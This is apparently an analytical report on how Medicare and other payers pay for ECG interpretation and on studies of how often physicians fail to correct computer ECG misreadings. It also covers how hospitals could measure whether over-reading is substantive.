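Medicare moved to a national fee schedule for doctors in 1992 under the Social Security Act's *Payment for Physicians' Services*. In the early 1990s, it also stopped paying separately for ECG interpretation and included the work in the fee for the visit or consultation. Congress reversed this in section 13514 of the budget act of August 1993, which required Medicare to pay for ECG interpretation separately again and to take its value out of the visit fees.

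The years when Medicare paid no separate fee for interpreting ECGs could serve as a natural test of whether the fee leads physicians to read them. If it does, physicians should have interpreted fewer ECGs during those years. Medicare claims are poor evidence of this, because an interpretation without a separate fee produces no separate claim. A researcher would need to compare signed hospital reports from before, during and after that period.

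The 1995 announcement offers only weak evidence that reading continued as before. In its summary of doctors' comments, emergency physicians object to unpaid work and cardiologists stress their qualifications, but nobody complains that ECGs had gone unread. However, the doctors were commenting on a different proposal two years later.

The same dispute later arose with private insurers. McKenzie (2010), in *Payment for ECG Interpretations*, described how Humana had been including 93010 in its payments for emergency visits. ACEP, where McKenzie was reimbursement director, filed a formal complaint in 2009, and Humana ended the practice in April 2010. It agreed to pay for one interpretation of each ECG, whichever was claimed first. McKenzie put the typical payment at $10 to $15, which he thought could add up to a significant sum for a group of physicians.

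### Who is paid for one emergency ECG

Suppose the man with chest pain from the first section is on Medicare, arrives at ten on Monday night and goes home after treatment. A cardiologist signs the final report on Tuesday morning. Before 1996, Medicare's policy on emergency ECGs centred on the hospital's cardiologist. ACEP's *Medicare Carriers Manual Part 3* reproduces the instruction that opened payment to the treating physician as well, and CMS still uses nearly the same wording. Whom Medicare pays depends on what each doctor writes and who sends a bill.

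| What the doctors do | Whom Medicare pays |
|---|---|
| The emergency physician writes "EKG-normal"; only the cardiologist bills for an interpretation | The cardiologist |
| Both write full reports and bill | Generally the first to bill; if the payer examines both claims, the doctor whose reading guided treatment |
| The cardiologist gives an opinion by phone during treatment and writes it up later | The cardiologist |
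| The cardiologist's later reading changes the diagnosis, and the records show it | Both doctors |

In the first case, the cardiologist is paid for a reading that came too late to affect the man's treatment. CMS tells its contractors to presume that a single claim is for the patient's care and not for the hospital's quality control. In one CMS example, a radiologist bills for reading a chest X-ray, which falls under the same section as ECGs. The reading is dated two days after the patient went home, and the contractor pays without investigating.

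The outcome of the second case changes if the emergency physician can show that his reading guided the treatment. Palmetto GBA's *X-rays or EKGs Furnished to Emergency Room Patients* (2020), a contractor's guidance on the rule, says that a reading made hours or days after the patient's care does not qualify. If the contractor has already paid the cardiologist, it can take the money back. Which reading qualifies does not depend on the cardiologist's specialty or on whether the hospital calls the report its official interpretation.

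Medicare therefore pays for a late reading if nobody else bills for it, but not if the treating doctor shows that his own came first. In a study of emergency radiology, the federal health department's inspectorate (HHS OIG) criticised the inconsistent guidance on timing. It recommended that Medicare adopt a single policy, either requiring readings at the time of care or identifying when a later one could still help the patient.

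The payment rules therefore do little to close the gap between treatment and formal confirmation. The coverage policy ties payment to a physician's presence in one narrow situation, when a portable X-ray supplier records an emergency ECG. Medicare then covers the ECG only if a physician is in attendance at the time or immediately afterwards.

Finding a mistake can bring a second fee only in the case in the table's last row, where the mistake is another doctor's. The cardiologist earns no more for correcting the computer's text than for leaving it unchanged.

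### Checking the report or checking the reading

In 1995 the medical director of one Medicare contractor pointed out that a claim form does not show whether the emergency physician has written a report. The agency answered that a physician who submits a claim is stating that the report exists. Another commenter complained that nurses or medical students often made the preliminary reading of emergency X-rays and that no staff emergency physician reviewed the films. The agency replied that a physician could not write an interpretation of an X-ray without personally viewing it.

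That assumption was reasonable for an X-ray film that came with no written findings, but it does not hold for a computer-read ECG, because the printed findings already cover most of ACEP's list. A doctor could barely glance at the tracing, copy those findings into a complete report, and make it look like a specialist's work by adding a line about the patient's symptoms and the previous ECG.

Advice to doctors on getting paid for reading ECGs focuses on how the report looks. In AAPC's *The Denial Is in the Details for Routine EKGs*, the physician-practice executive Kenneth DeHart recommends commenting on at least the rhythm, the rate and the shapes of the QRS complex and ST segment. He judges a report by whether it resembles one a cardiologist might write. A doctor who follows this advice may well look harder at the tracing in order to describe the ST segment, but could instead copy the description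 if the computer has already printed one above the tracing.

The Social Security Administration's guidance on Medicare comes closer to requiring an examination. It allows a physician to interpret an ECG sent over a telephone line, but the physician must have the actual tracing, not someone's verbal description of it. Having the tracing does not ensure that the physician examines it closely. For 24-hour recordings, the coverage policy describes a computer analysing the data and a physician interpreting "the computer-generated report".

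Auditors also work from documents. *Electrocardiogram, tracing only, CPT® 93005* describes a late-2023 review of claims for ECG tracings in which the contractor Noridian gave providers 45 days to send their records and denied claims if the records did not arrive. In the radiology study, HHS OIG found that about 71 percent of emergency X-ray reports from 2008 departed from at least one of the documentation practices suggested by the American College of Radiology. This figure doesn't measure how many X-rays the radiologists misread or failed to examine, because the headings in a report don't show how carefully the radiologist read the X-ray.

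Priority Health asks doctors to list their disagreements with the computer's reading, which is a better test than most of whether they looked at the tracing. A doctor who writes that the computer mistook a paced rhythm for left bundle branch block has almost certainly looked. But the computer is often right, and then the doctor has nothing to list. To find out whether a doctor's agreement reflected a real review, an insurer would have to compare a sample of signed reports with their tracings, which the Medicare payment rules do not require.

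### Outside the United States

The codes and Medicare rules are American. In Britain's National Health Service, hospitals employ most of their doctors on salaries, so a doctor normally earns no fee for signing an individual ECG. The duty to read it comes from the doctor's professional obligations and the hospital's policies. Without a fee, there is no billing reason to write a longer report and no financial reason to have a cardiologist sign a tracing that another doctor has already acted on. Medicare generally doesn't pay for services performed outside the United States. CMS lists ECG interpretation as a service that doctors can perform remotely, but a US hospital that sent its overnight ECGs to a cardiologist in another country could not normally expect Medicare to pay for the readings.

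## Do physicians catch the computer's ECG errors?

Physicians catch many of the computer's errors, but in four studies of real patients' ECGs, they left between 15 and 47 percent of its mistakes about atrial fibrillation uncorrected. The share of wrong machine readings that a human reviewer leaves uncorrected is called the error-acceptance rate.

In field studies, researchers look for wrong computer readings in patients' files and find out what the doctors did about them. These studies show what happened to patients, but not whether the computer's reading caused a doctor's mistake. To test that, researchers run experiments in which they give doctors tracings with and without a computer's suggestion.

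### False atrial fibrillation in real patients

In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) reread 2,298 ECGs that a computer had labelled atrial fibrillation. The label was wrong on 442 ECGs (19 percent) from 382 patients. The doctor who had ordered the ECG failed to correct the mistake for 92 of those patients (24 percent).

As a result, 39 patients received inappropriate treatment, including blood thinners and drugs to control heart rhythm, and 90 had unnecessary tests. Forty-three patients ended up with a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, the kind that comes and goes. This consequence may have lasted longer, because the diagnosis is hard to disprove. A normal ECG a month later is what a doctor would expect to see between episodes.

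*Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?*, a 2025 commentary on automation bias, states that a 2004 study found that doctors left more than two-thirds of false atrial fibrillation tracings uncorrected and that a third of the cases led to inappropriate drugs. The description fits the study by Bogun and colleagues, but they reported that the error went uncorrected in 24 percent of patients and that 10 percent were wrongly treated. Counting tracings instead of patients would not raise the uncorrected share to two-thirds. If doctors corrected every false label for the other 290 patients, they corrected at least 290 of the 442 tracings, so at most 34 percent went uncorrected. The commentary's two references for the claim are papers on how people monitor automated systems, one of them in a flight simulator.

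Two other studies found rates, one above 24 percent and one below. For *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (2012), Bae, Lee and colleagues had two cardiologists reread 10,279 ECGs. The hospital's doctors had corrected 85 percent of the computer's false atrial fibrillation readings, according to a later summary by Lindow, Kron and colleagues.

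Smith, Rapin and colleagues (2019), in *A deep neural network for 12-lead electrocardiogram interpretation outperforms a conventional algorithm*, examined 24,123 consecutive ECGs that a program called Veritas had read and physicians had then reviewed. When Veritas was wrong about atrial fibrillation, the reviewed result was right 62 percent of the time (uncertainty range 52 to 71 percent), so the physicians let about 38 percent of these errors through. A neural network was right on 90 percent of the same tracings, but this comparison favors the network because it includes only tracings that Veritas got wrong.

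The highest error-acceptance rate comes from primary care. In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) examined six months of ECGs from 31 Swedish health centres. They included 988 adults for whom the Glasgow program had mentioned atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm that doctors also treat with blood thinners. Expert readers found that the program was wrong for 89 of them, most often because extra heartbeats had made a normal rhythm irregular. In the 77 of these cases where the primary care doctor's own interpretation was on file, the doctor had accepted the error in 36 and corrected it in 41.

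| Study | Who reviewed the computer's reading | Errors left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Bae and colleagues | Hospital doctors | 15% |
| Bogun and colleagues | Hospital doctors who had ordered the ECG | 24% |
| Smith and colleagues | Over-reading physicians | about 38% |
| Lindow and colleagues | Primary care doctors | 47% |

The studies used different software and counted errors differently, so the table is a poor guide to which specialty reviews ECGs best. In the Swedish records, primary care doctors asked a cardiologist about the tracing in nine cases, and the cardiologist corrected the diagnosis every time. This comparison is more direct, but it covers only nine cases, and a doctor who asks for a second opinion probably already doubts the computer's reading.

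Twelve of the Swedish patients started blood thinners that they didn't need. Their records include no major bleeds, but twelve patients are too few for that to be very reassuring. Lindow and colleagues cite a rate of 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds a year for every 100 patients on these drugs, which would mean at most about 0.5 major bleeds a year among the twelve. Five of them later received the correct diagnosis, either at follow-up or from the regional service that manages blood thinners. Every Swedish patient who starts the drugs is referred to such a service, so the researchers propose that skilled ECG readers there check each tracing again. That would catch false alarms before years of treatment, but it wouldn't help patients whose fibrillation the computer had missed.

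The field studies have a similar limitation. Bogun's and Lindow's teams both started from tracings the computer had labelled abnormal, so they could count false alarms but not missed cases. They also relied on what doctors wrote down. Most importantly, they could not tell why a doctor left a false label in place. The doctor may have followed the computer, or may have been unable to identify the rhythm with or without it.

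### Reading with and without a suggestion

Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti separated these two explanations in a randomised trial published in 2003, which Lindow and colleagues summarise. Internal medicine residents read two equally difficult sets of ECGs, one with the computer's interpretation and one without. Half the residents had the computer's help on the first set and the other half had it on the second, so a difference between the sets could not produce the result. Two cardiologists decided whether the computer was right. The table shows the share of tracings that the residents interpreted correctly.

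| | Without the computer's reading | With the computer's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Tracings the computer read correctly | 53% | 68% |
| Tracings the computer read wrongly | 57% | 48% |

A correct computer reading raised the residents' accuracy by 15 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by 9. Without the computer's reading, the residents did slightly better on the tracings it got wrong than on those it got right. They could have provided the independent check that review is meant to supply, but seeing the computer's wrong readings made them worse at it.

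Novotny, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, ran a much larger experiment with 30 junior doctors at a hospital in Brno, in the Czech Republic. Half were training in cardiology and half in fields such as cancer and blood disease. Each doctor read the same 100 tracings three times, four weeks apart, for a total of 9,000 interpretations. In one round, the doctors saw no suggestions. In another, each tracing came with one suggested diagnosis, and the researchers had deliberately made half of these wrong. In the final round, each tracing came with four suggestions, exactly one of which was right. Half the doctors started with the unaided round and half with the single suggestions, to even out the effect of practice.

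The cardiology trainees agreed with 89.6 percent of the correct single suggestions and 30.7 percent of the wrong ones. The other doctors agreed with 87.5 percent of the correct ones and 42.3 percent of the wrong ones. Few doctors took part, so the gap between the groups on wrong suggestions may be due to chance. When the suggestion was correct, the two groups were equally accurate, although the cardiology trainees did better in the experiment as a whole.

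Bond, Novotny and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the same interpretations in *Automation bias in medicine* and reported that a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by 43.2 percent among the cardiology trainees and 58.95 percent among the others. They probably compared wrong suggestions with correct ones, whereas Tsai's trial compared wrong suggestions with none, which may be why its drop looks far smaller.

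The statistical model in the original analysis supports this explanation. It estimates the odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Compared with the odds after a wrong suggestion, the odds were 1.40 times as high with no suggestion and 10.87 times as high with a correct one. At a ratio of 1.40, a wrong suggestion can't reduce accuracy by more than 29 percent, whatever the doctor's starting accuracy. A doctor who is right 57 percent of the time alone would be right about 49 percent of the time with a wrong suggestion, which is very close to the result for Tsai's residents. Wrong advice therefore did moderate harm in both experiments compared with no advice. The bigger percentages also include the loss of the help that correct advice would have given.

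Two smaller experiments suggest that the effect can be stronger and can extend to treatment decisions. In a study of simulated cases by Hillson and colleagues, also summarised by Lindow and colleagues, computer readings made primary care physicians more accurate overall and cut their reading time by a quarter. But the computer got the rhythm wrong on two ECGs, and only 24 percent of the physicians corrected one error and 10 percent the other. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) gave 105 residents a brief case and one ECG and asked them to choose a treatment. According to Novotny and colleagues, the computer's mistake affected how aggressively the residents treated the patient.

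### Why doctors go along with a wrong reading

Novotny and colleagues favour anchoring as the explanation, in which people start from the first answer offered and adjust too little. The computer's text sits above the tracing, so a doctor may well read "atrial fibrillation" before looking for P waves, and then see an irregular rhythm as confirmation. The drop in accuracy fits this account, but the experiment recorded only the doctors' answers and their confidence, so it can't show when during the reading the suggestion began to influence them.

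A second possibility is that doctors stop searching once they have an answer. *Tell Me or Show Me?* (Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues, 2025) used eye tracking to record where physicians in Würzburg, Germany, looked as they read ECGs, and for how long. The 23 participants saw three tracings with a written diagnosis, three with the relevant segments marked in colour and three with no help. The written diagnosis made them more accurate, but they spent about the same share of their viewing time on the relevant segments, 32 percent with the diagnosis and 31 percent with no help.

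That result is only weak evidence against reduced search, because every suggestion was correct and a share of viewing time doesn't show whether the doctors finished sooner. The faster reading in Hillson's study could reflect less searching, or just less time spent deciding what to write. Most eye-tracking research on ECGs has dealt with other questions. *A systematic review of eye-tracking technology in electrocardiogram interpretation research* (Amani-Beni, Darouei and colleagues, 2025) found 19 studies with 573 participants. The studies compared experts with novices, page layouts, or teaching methods, and none of those in the review's table had given readers a computer's diagnosis. Experts looked at the critical leads sooner and finished faster, so an over-reader's short reading time may reflect skill rather than carelessness.

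Doctors may also see evidence against the computer's reading but lose the confidence to overrule it. The Brno doctors rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. When cardiology trainees gave the right answer, their confidence averaged 8.40 if the suggestion was also right and 7.76 if it was wrong. The other doctors averaged 7.47 and 7.05. Doctors who overruled a wrong suggestion were thus a little less sure of their answers. A less certain doctor might have given way, although the drop in confidence could also be a sensible response to disagreement.

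Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. The cardiology trainees remained more confident than the others even when examiners classed their answers as dangerously wrong. Bond and colleagues tried to predict whether an interpretation was correct from the reader's confidence, age, experience and specialty. Their best model was right 64.67 percent of the time, about 6.6 points better than always giving the most common answer. A hospital that sent tracings for a second reading only when the first doctor felt unsure would miss many errors.

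Limited expertise probably explains more than any of these. *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* cites a meta-analysis in which the median accuracy of unaided ECG reading was 42 percent for medical students and 74.9 percent for cardiologists. It also cites a study in which most doctors, including many cardiologists, could not correctly recognise a long QT interval, an abnormality that programs also miss.

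Tsai's figures give a rough idea of how many errors the computer's reading adds. On tracings that the computer misread, residents were wrong 43 percent of the time without its reading and 52 percent of the time with it. They would probably have made most of their errors without it, though not always the same ones. Preventing those errors would take more skill at reading ECGs, and warning doctors about automation bias would do little.

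### When the advice does more good than harm

Defenders of computer readings can point out that a study of wrong advice covers only the exceptions. The computer is usually right, and correct advice helps. GE HealthCare, which sells such software, cites research by the physician Anthony Kashou in *The future of algorithms for ECG interpretation* as showing that computer readings improve the accuracy of doctors who are not cardiologists. The independent Brno study also found that doctors were more accurate on average with single suggestions than with none, even though half the suggestions were wrong.

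Tsai's figures can be used to work out how accurate a computer has to be before its advice helps overall. Let *a* be the proportion of tracings that the computer reads correctly. Correct readings add 15 points to the residents' accuracy and wrong ones subtract 9, so the overall change in percentage points is

15*a* − 9(1 − *a*) = 24*a* − 9.

The program's advice makes these residents more accurate on average if the program is right more than 37.5 percent of the time (*a* > 0.375), and less accurate if it is right less often than that. The next table applies the formula to machine accuracies from earlier in the report.

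| Tracings | Computer right | Change in residents' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All rhythms (Shah and Rubin) | 88.0% | +12.1 points |
| All tracings, counting any mistake (Kraik and colleagues) | about 61% | +5.6 points |
| Rhythms other than sinus (Shah and Rubin) | 53.5% | +3.8 points |
| Paced rhythms (NewYork-Presbyterian) | 24.8% | −3.0 points |

The advice helps in every row but the last. On those figures, the hospital would have done better to hide the computer's rhythm reading from residents whenever the patient had a pacemaker, although pacemaker detection has since improved. This problem would not show up in an average across all patients, because paced rhythms are a small part of the total.

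The formula assumes that doctors respond to a wrong reading the same way no matter how often the computer errs. In practice, they may trust a better program more and catch fewer of its mistakes. This could not overturn the result for a very accurate program. Suppose a program is right 95 percent of the time and residents never correct it. They would get none of the misread tracings right, compared with 57 percent when reading alone, which would lower their overall accuracy by 2.9 points. The 15-point gain on the other tracings would still raise it by 14.3 points.

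Some errors are more serious than others, however, and a count of correct answers doesn't reflect this. A wrong reading that hides a heart attack can harm a patient far more than a correct reading of a harmless extra beat can help one. If a program is right 88 percent of the time, the mistakes caused by its wrong advice would have to be about 12 times as serious, on average, as the mistakes prevented by its correct advice for the harm to outweigh the benefit. That seems unlikely across all ECGs but quite possible for particular statements, such as a false "normal" on a patient with chest pain.

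Showing doctors the computer's reading raises their average accuracy, which is a strong reason to do it. But it also makes them less accurate on the tracings the computer misreads, so the case for relying on them to correct its errors is weaker.

Reviewers can also reject correct readings. The cardiology trainees in Brno rejected 10.4 percent of correct suggestions and 69.3 percent of wrong ones. At those rates, if they reviewed 1,000 readings from a program that was right 88 percent of the time, they would reject 83 of its 120 errors and 92 of its 880 correct readings, so more than half of their rejections would be mistaken. They might be less suspicious of a program that didn't err half the time, but then they would probably reject fewer of its errors too. Even in Würzburg, where every written diagnosis was correct, the physicians' average accuracy was only 80 percent when they had the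 diagnosis.

### Would an experienced cardiologist do better?

The experiments with residents and other junior doctors may make review look weaker than it is in practice. A cardiologist who over-reads ECGs every day has far more experience and usually has the patient's earlier tracings for comparison. Novotny and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they wanted to test senior doctors but could not get enough of their time. They also gave the doctors they tested no medical history.

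Greater expertise very likely helps. In Brno, the cardiology trainees accepted fewer wrong suggestions than the other doctors, though chance could explain the difference. The cardiologists whom Swedish doctors consulted made no recorded mistakes. At the Los Angeles hospital studied by Chiu and colleagues, physicians with less than 15 years' experience were the least likely to change the computer's report, but this doesn't show who caught more of its errors.

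An experiment on mammograms suggests that experience does not fully protect readers from being misled by a computer's errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggested rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The sizes of these drops don't carry over to cardiology, because mammograms are not ECGs and the researchers chose the error rate.

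The closest evidence for ECGs comes from Smith and colleagues, whose physicians were doing real over-reading and left about 38 percent of the computer's atrial fibrillation errors uncorrected. The experiments may also make review look better than it is, because doctors who see a wrong suggestion on every second tracing have good reason to stay alert, while an over-reader may read many correct reports in a row before reaching a wrong one.

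Doctors' distrust of the software does not appear to offer much protection either. *Contrasting Attitudes Towards Current and Future AI Applications for Computerised Interpretation* (2024) reports interviews with 23 clinicians in Britain's National Health Service, most of whom said they did not trust computer ECG readings. One called them "wildly inaccurate" and another "dangerous", and some had been taught to ignore them. A few used the computer only to check an interpretation they had already made. Nobody tested whether these clinicians resisted wrong readings better than their colleagues did. The junior doctors in the experiments are also a better comparison than these clinicians for an emergency physician acting on the preliminary report.

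### Changing what the reader sees

Novotny and colleagues recommend that ECG machines print several possible diagnoses instead of one, so that the doctor has to choose. In their experiment, the odds of a correct answer were 4.43 times as high with four suggestions as with a single wrong one. Results were better than with four suggestions only when the machine gave a single correct one.

The test design favored this idea. One of the four suggestions was always right, so the doctors only had to pick from a list, whereas in the unaided round they had to write the diagnosis themselves. They were also seeing the same 100 tracings for the third time. A real program that misreads a paced rhythm may well leave the correct answer off its list. A fair test would compare one suggestion with several from the same fallible program, with the right answer sometimes missing from both.

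Marking the tracing is another option. In Würzburg, coloured marks raised the share of viewing time that physicians spent on the relevant segments to 50 percent. Accuracy was 56 percent with the bare tracing, 66 percent with the marks and 80 percent with the written diagnosis, but only the difference between the written diagnosis and the bare tracing was statistically reliable. Many participants found the marks distracting and hard to ignore. The marks were always correct in this study, and misplaced marks could pull attention away from the part of the tracing that would expose an error.

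*Fool Me Once?* (2024), a large experiment outside electrocardiography, found that clinicians relied far too heavily on AI advice when it came with a written explanation. Written explanations could help when the researchers combined them with a visual display of what had influenced the AI. An explanation's usefulness depended strongly on whether its quality matched that of the advice, and a convincing explanation of a wrong answer is the worst combination for a reviewer. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a conventional ECG printout, which gives a confident statement with little or no explanation.

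Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest a simpler change: showing the computer's diagnosis only when the doctor asks for it. The doctor could then form an opinion first and use the computer to challenge it, as some of their participants already tried to do. The usual over-reading screen gives the cardiologist no time to do this, because it shows the tracing and the proposed wording side by side. Grundgeiger and colleagues did not test their suggestion, and an experiment in which the advice is always right could not show whether it helps doctors catch errors. It would also slow the work down, because the doctor would no longer start with a draft, which is part of the appeal of a computer reading.

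## Measuring whether ECG over-reading is substantive

A hospital that keeps both the computer's reading and the version the physician signed can count the changes without rereading any tracings. The count doesn't show whether the changes were right or how many errors the physician left in. To find that out, experts have to determine what each tracing showed, and their time is the main expense of any serious check on over-reading.

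### Six measures and their limits

In the formulas below, a machine report is wrong if it contains a mistake that a physician ought to correct. If the reader changes a wrong report but leaves the mistake in, the report counts as uncorrected. A blinded second reader sees neither the computer's text nor the first reader's.

| Measure | Formula | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Edit rate | Reports with any change ÷ all reports reviewed | Whether the changes were right, or what the reader missed |
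| Error-acceptance rate | Wrong machine reports left uncorrected ÷ all wrong machine reports | Why the reader left them |
| Unnecessary-edit rate | Correct machine reports that the reader changed ÷ all correct machine reports | Whether the change did harm or only altered the style |
| Reading time | Time of signing − time of opening | Whether the reader was looking at the tracing |
| Agreement with a blinded second reading | Signed reports that match the second reading ÷ all reports read twice | Who is right when the readers differ, or whether both are wrong when they agree |
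| Detection of inserted errors | Inserted errors that the reader corrected ÷ all inserted errors | How well the reader catches other kinds of mistake |

The first three measures are connected. Let *e* be the share of machine reports that are wrong, *m* the error-acceptance rate and *u* the unnecessary-edit rate. If every change to a wrong report corrects it, then

edit rate = *e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*u*.

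A hospital can't work out *m* from its edit rate alone. Even if it also knows how often the computer is wrong, it has one equation and two unknowns. A falling edit rate could mean that the software has improved, that physicians have stopped making minor wording changes, or that they are missing more errors.

An unnecessary edit may be harmless, as when a physician adds "unchanged since last March" to a correct report. Payers like to see such comparisons. Calling a normal tracing abnormal is worse, because it can lead to tests the patient doesn't need. PRECISE-ECG, a trial registered by the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil, will measure how often specialists make this mistake with and without help from a neural network. The registry lists the trial as not yet enrolling.

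Very short reading times deserve investigation, since nobody can examine twelve leads in two seconds, but an ordinary reading time is only weak evidence that the reading was accurate. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence-powered smartphone application in the UK clinical settings*, healthcare professionals spent an average of 21.9 seconds on an ECG showing a heart attack at the front of the heart and diagnosed it correctly 92.1 percent of the time. They spent an average of 22.8 seconds on one showing a heart attack at the back, but were right only 60.5 percent of the time.

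A hospital can test readers with inserted errors by taking an archived tracing whose diagnosis experts have already settled, putting a false machine statement on it and adding it to the reader's queue. The false statement never reaches a patient who is waiting for treatment. Of the six measures, this is the most direct test of whether review is substantive. The inserted errors must be rare, or they may make the reader more alert than usual.

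### Edit rates at Cedars-Sinai

Chiu and colleagues measured the edit rate at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center, the Los Angeles hospital whose deletions of infarct statements were discussed earlier. The hospital recorded 769,088 resting ECGs from 2011 to 2023. The researchers excluded reports that no physician had reviewed and those by physicians who changed more than 95 percent of their reports. For eight physicians who had read very large numbers of ECGs, they used a random sample of 10,000 each. The final sample contained 159,630 reports by 104 physicians, half of whom contributed 177 or fewer.

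Physicians had changed 49,889 of these reports, or 31.3 percent. Any difference in the text counted as a change, whether it corrected a typing error or retracted a diagnosis of a heart attack. Leaving out the heaviest editors lowered the figure, and sampling the eight busiest readers reduced those readers' influence on it. The figure is therefore the edit rate for the sample, and the hospital's overall rate could be quite different.

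The rate fell overall, but not steadily. The last column gives the version of GE's 12SL program that read the largest share of each period's ECGs, calculated from the study's counts.

| Period | Reports | Edit rate | Most common 12SL version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 49,185 | 42.2% | 20 (62%) |
| 2013–14 | 13,110 | 30.9% | 22 (44%) |
| 2015–16 | 9,600 | 47.6% | 22 (88%) |
| 2017–18 | 10,838 | 39.4% | 22 (72%) |
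| 2019–20 | 11,973 | 21.7% | 22 (65%) |
| 2021–22 | 23,343 | 25.6% | 23 (51%) |
| 2023 | 41,572 | 18.4% | 23 (98%) |

Better software may explain some of the decline, as Chiu and colleagues suggest, but it can't explain all of it. Even if physicians changed every 2015–16 report from other versions of the software, they must have changed at least 40.7 percent of those from version 22. Even if they changed none of the other versions' reports in 2019–20, they changed at most 33.4 percent of version 22's. The edit rate for a single version therefore fell by more than seven percentage points in four years. The physicians or patients may have been different by then, or the same physicians may have become more willing to accept the computer's wording. The researchers acknowledge that they could not account for staff turnover or changes in the hospital's practices.

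Differences between readers are just as hard to interpret. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7 percent of reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5 percent, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4 percent. The paper describes this as a rising trend with experience, but the most senior group's rate was much closer to the most junior group's than to that of the group in between. When the computer used a term about pacemakers, the eight busiest readers removed it 76.0 percent of the time and the others 51.3 percent. The busiest readers may have caught more mistakes or just preferred different wording.

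Physicians changed reports at similar rates whether ECGs were recorded outside normal hours (32.0 percent) or during them (30.4 percent), calculated from the study's counts. Rates were also similar across the hospital, from 32.1 percent on general wards to 33.8 percent in intensive care.

The changes to particular terms are more informative than the total. Physicians added "electronic ventricular pacemaker" to 1,826 reports, which raised the number containing it from 446 to 2,036. They removed "inferior infarct" from 1,925 reports (32.0 percent of those that contained it) and "anterior infarct" from 1,371 (44.6 percent). They removed terms related to poor blood supply to the heart, including the infarct statements, 39.4 percent of the time when the computer had used them, and added them only 0.13 percent of the time when it had not. Edits on this scale show that at least some physicians were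 reading the tracings. But the study had no independent reading to compare with the signed reports, so nobody knows how many of the "anterior infarct" statements that physicians left in place were also false.

*Beyond Machine Interpretation* (Kwak, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that over-reading adds something. The study used more than two million ECGs that had both a machine reading and an expert one. Models trained on the experts' over-reads were consistently more accurate than models trained on the machine's labels, especially for rare conditions. If the experts had simply signed the computer's readings, the two sets of labels would have been the same. The study shows that over-reading is worth something on average, but a hospital can't use it to tell which of its readers do it well.

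### Two readers with the same edit rate

In an invented example, two physicians each review 10,000 ECGs, of which the computer has misread 1,200. Both change 3,130 reports, the same proportion as at Cedars-Sinai. Reader A corrects 1,140 of the errors and Reader B corrects 400. Their other changes harmlessly reword correct reports.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Edit rate | 31.3% | 31.3% |
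| Machine errors corrected | 1,140 | 400 |
| Error-acceptance rate | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| Correct reports changed | 1,990 | 2,730 |
| Unnecessary-edit rate | 22.6% | 31.0% |
| Wrong reports signed | 60 | 800 |

B signs more than 13 times as many wrong reports as A, but a manager who looked only at edit rates would think the two equally careful. B makes thousands of edits, but most are about style.

Overall agreement with a second reading is not much better at revealing B's inadequate review. If the second reader were always right, A's signed reports would match in 99.4 percent of cases and B's in 92.0 percent. B's score is only 4 percentage points above the 88.0 percent that a physician would get by signing every report unread. The error-acceptance rate separates the two readers clearly because it excludes the 8,800 reports that needed no correction.

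### Rereading signed reports at the Mayo Clinic

*An artificial intelligence–enabled ECG algorithm for comprehensive ECG interpretation* (Kashou, Mulpuru and colleagues, 2021) compared three interpretations of each of 500 random ECGs recorded at the Mayo Clinic between 2007 and 2017: the 12SL program's text, the output of a new neural network, and the final report signed by a cardiologist with access to the patient's clinical information. Three heart-rhythm specialists scored the interpretations against the tracings without knowing their source. They rated an interpretation "ideal" if it needed no change, "acceptable" if it needed at most minor edits, and "unacceptable" if it contained errors that required revision. The table shows the average of the three specialists' scores.

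| Interpretation | Ideal | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12SL program | 63.9% | 22.7% | 13.5% |
| Neural network | 70.5% | 21.3% | 8.2% |
| Signed clinical report | 74.5% | 19.5% | 6.0% |

All three specialists rejected the 12SL text most often and the signed reports least often, so the clinical process improved on the computer's text. The neural network's text came close to the signed reports, and the difference between their average scores was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Mayo and some of the researchers had filed or planned patents on AI for ECGs. The network was also trained on Mayo cardiologists' readings, so it may have reproduced their habits and mistakes.

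The scores also put an upper limit on the share of the program's errors that the cardiologists accepted. Across 1,500 judgements, the specialists rejected the 12SL text 202 times and the signed report 90 times. If all 90 were computer errors that the cardiologists had left in, they accepted 45 percent of the errors the specialists found in the 12SL text. The true share is lower if the cardiologists introduced some of the 90 themselves. But the limit is about 30 percent by one specialist's scores and 64 percent by another's.

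This calculation leaves out an important group. For 205 of the 500 ECGs, all three interpretations were identical, and Kashou and colleagues counted them as ideal without asking a specialist to review them. In each case, the cardiologist had signed the same interpretation that the computer gave. Most were probably right, but some could contain errors that the cardiologist approved, particularly if the network had learned to make the same errors.

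### When the second reader is wrong

The Mayo specialists often disagreed about which reports were unacceptable. One rejected 2.8 percent of the signed reports and another 10.6 percent. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.19 and 0.27 for the signed reports. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all the reports are good, but a physician audited by only one colleague still has grounds to complain, because the rejection rate can almost quadruple depending on who judges.

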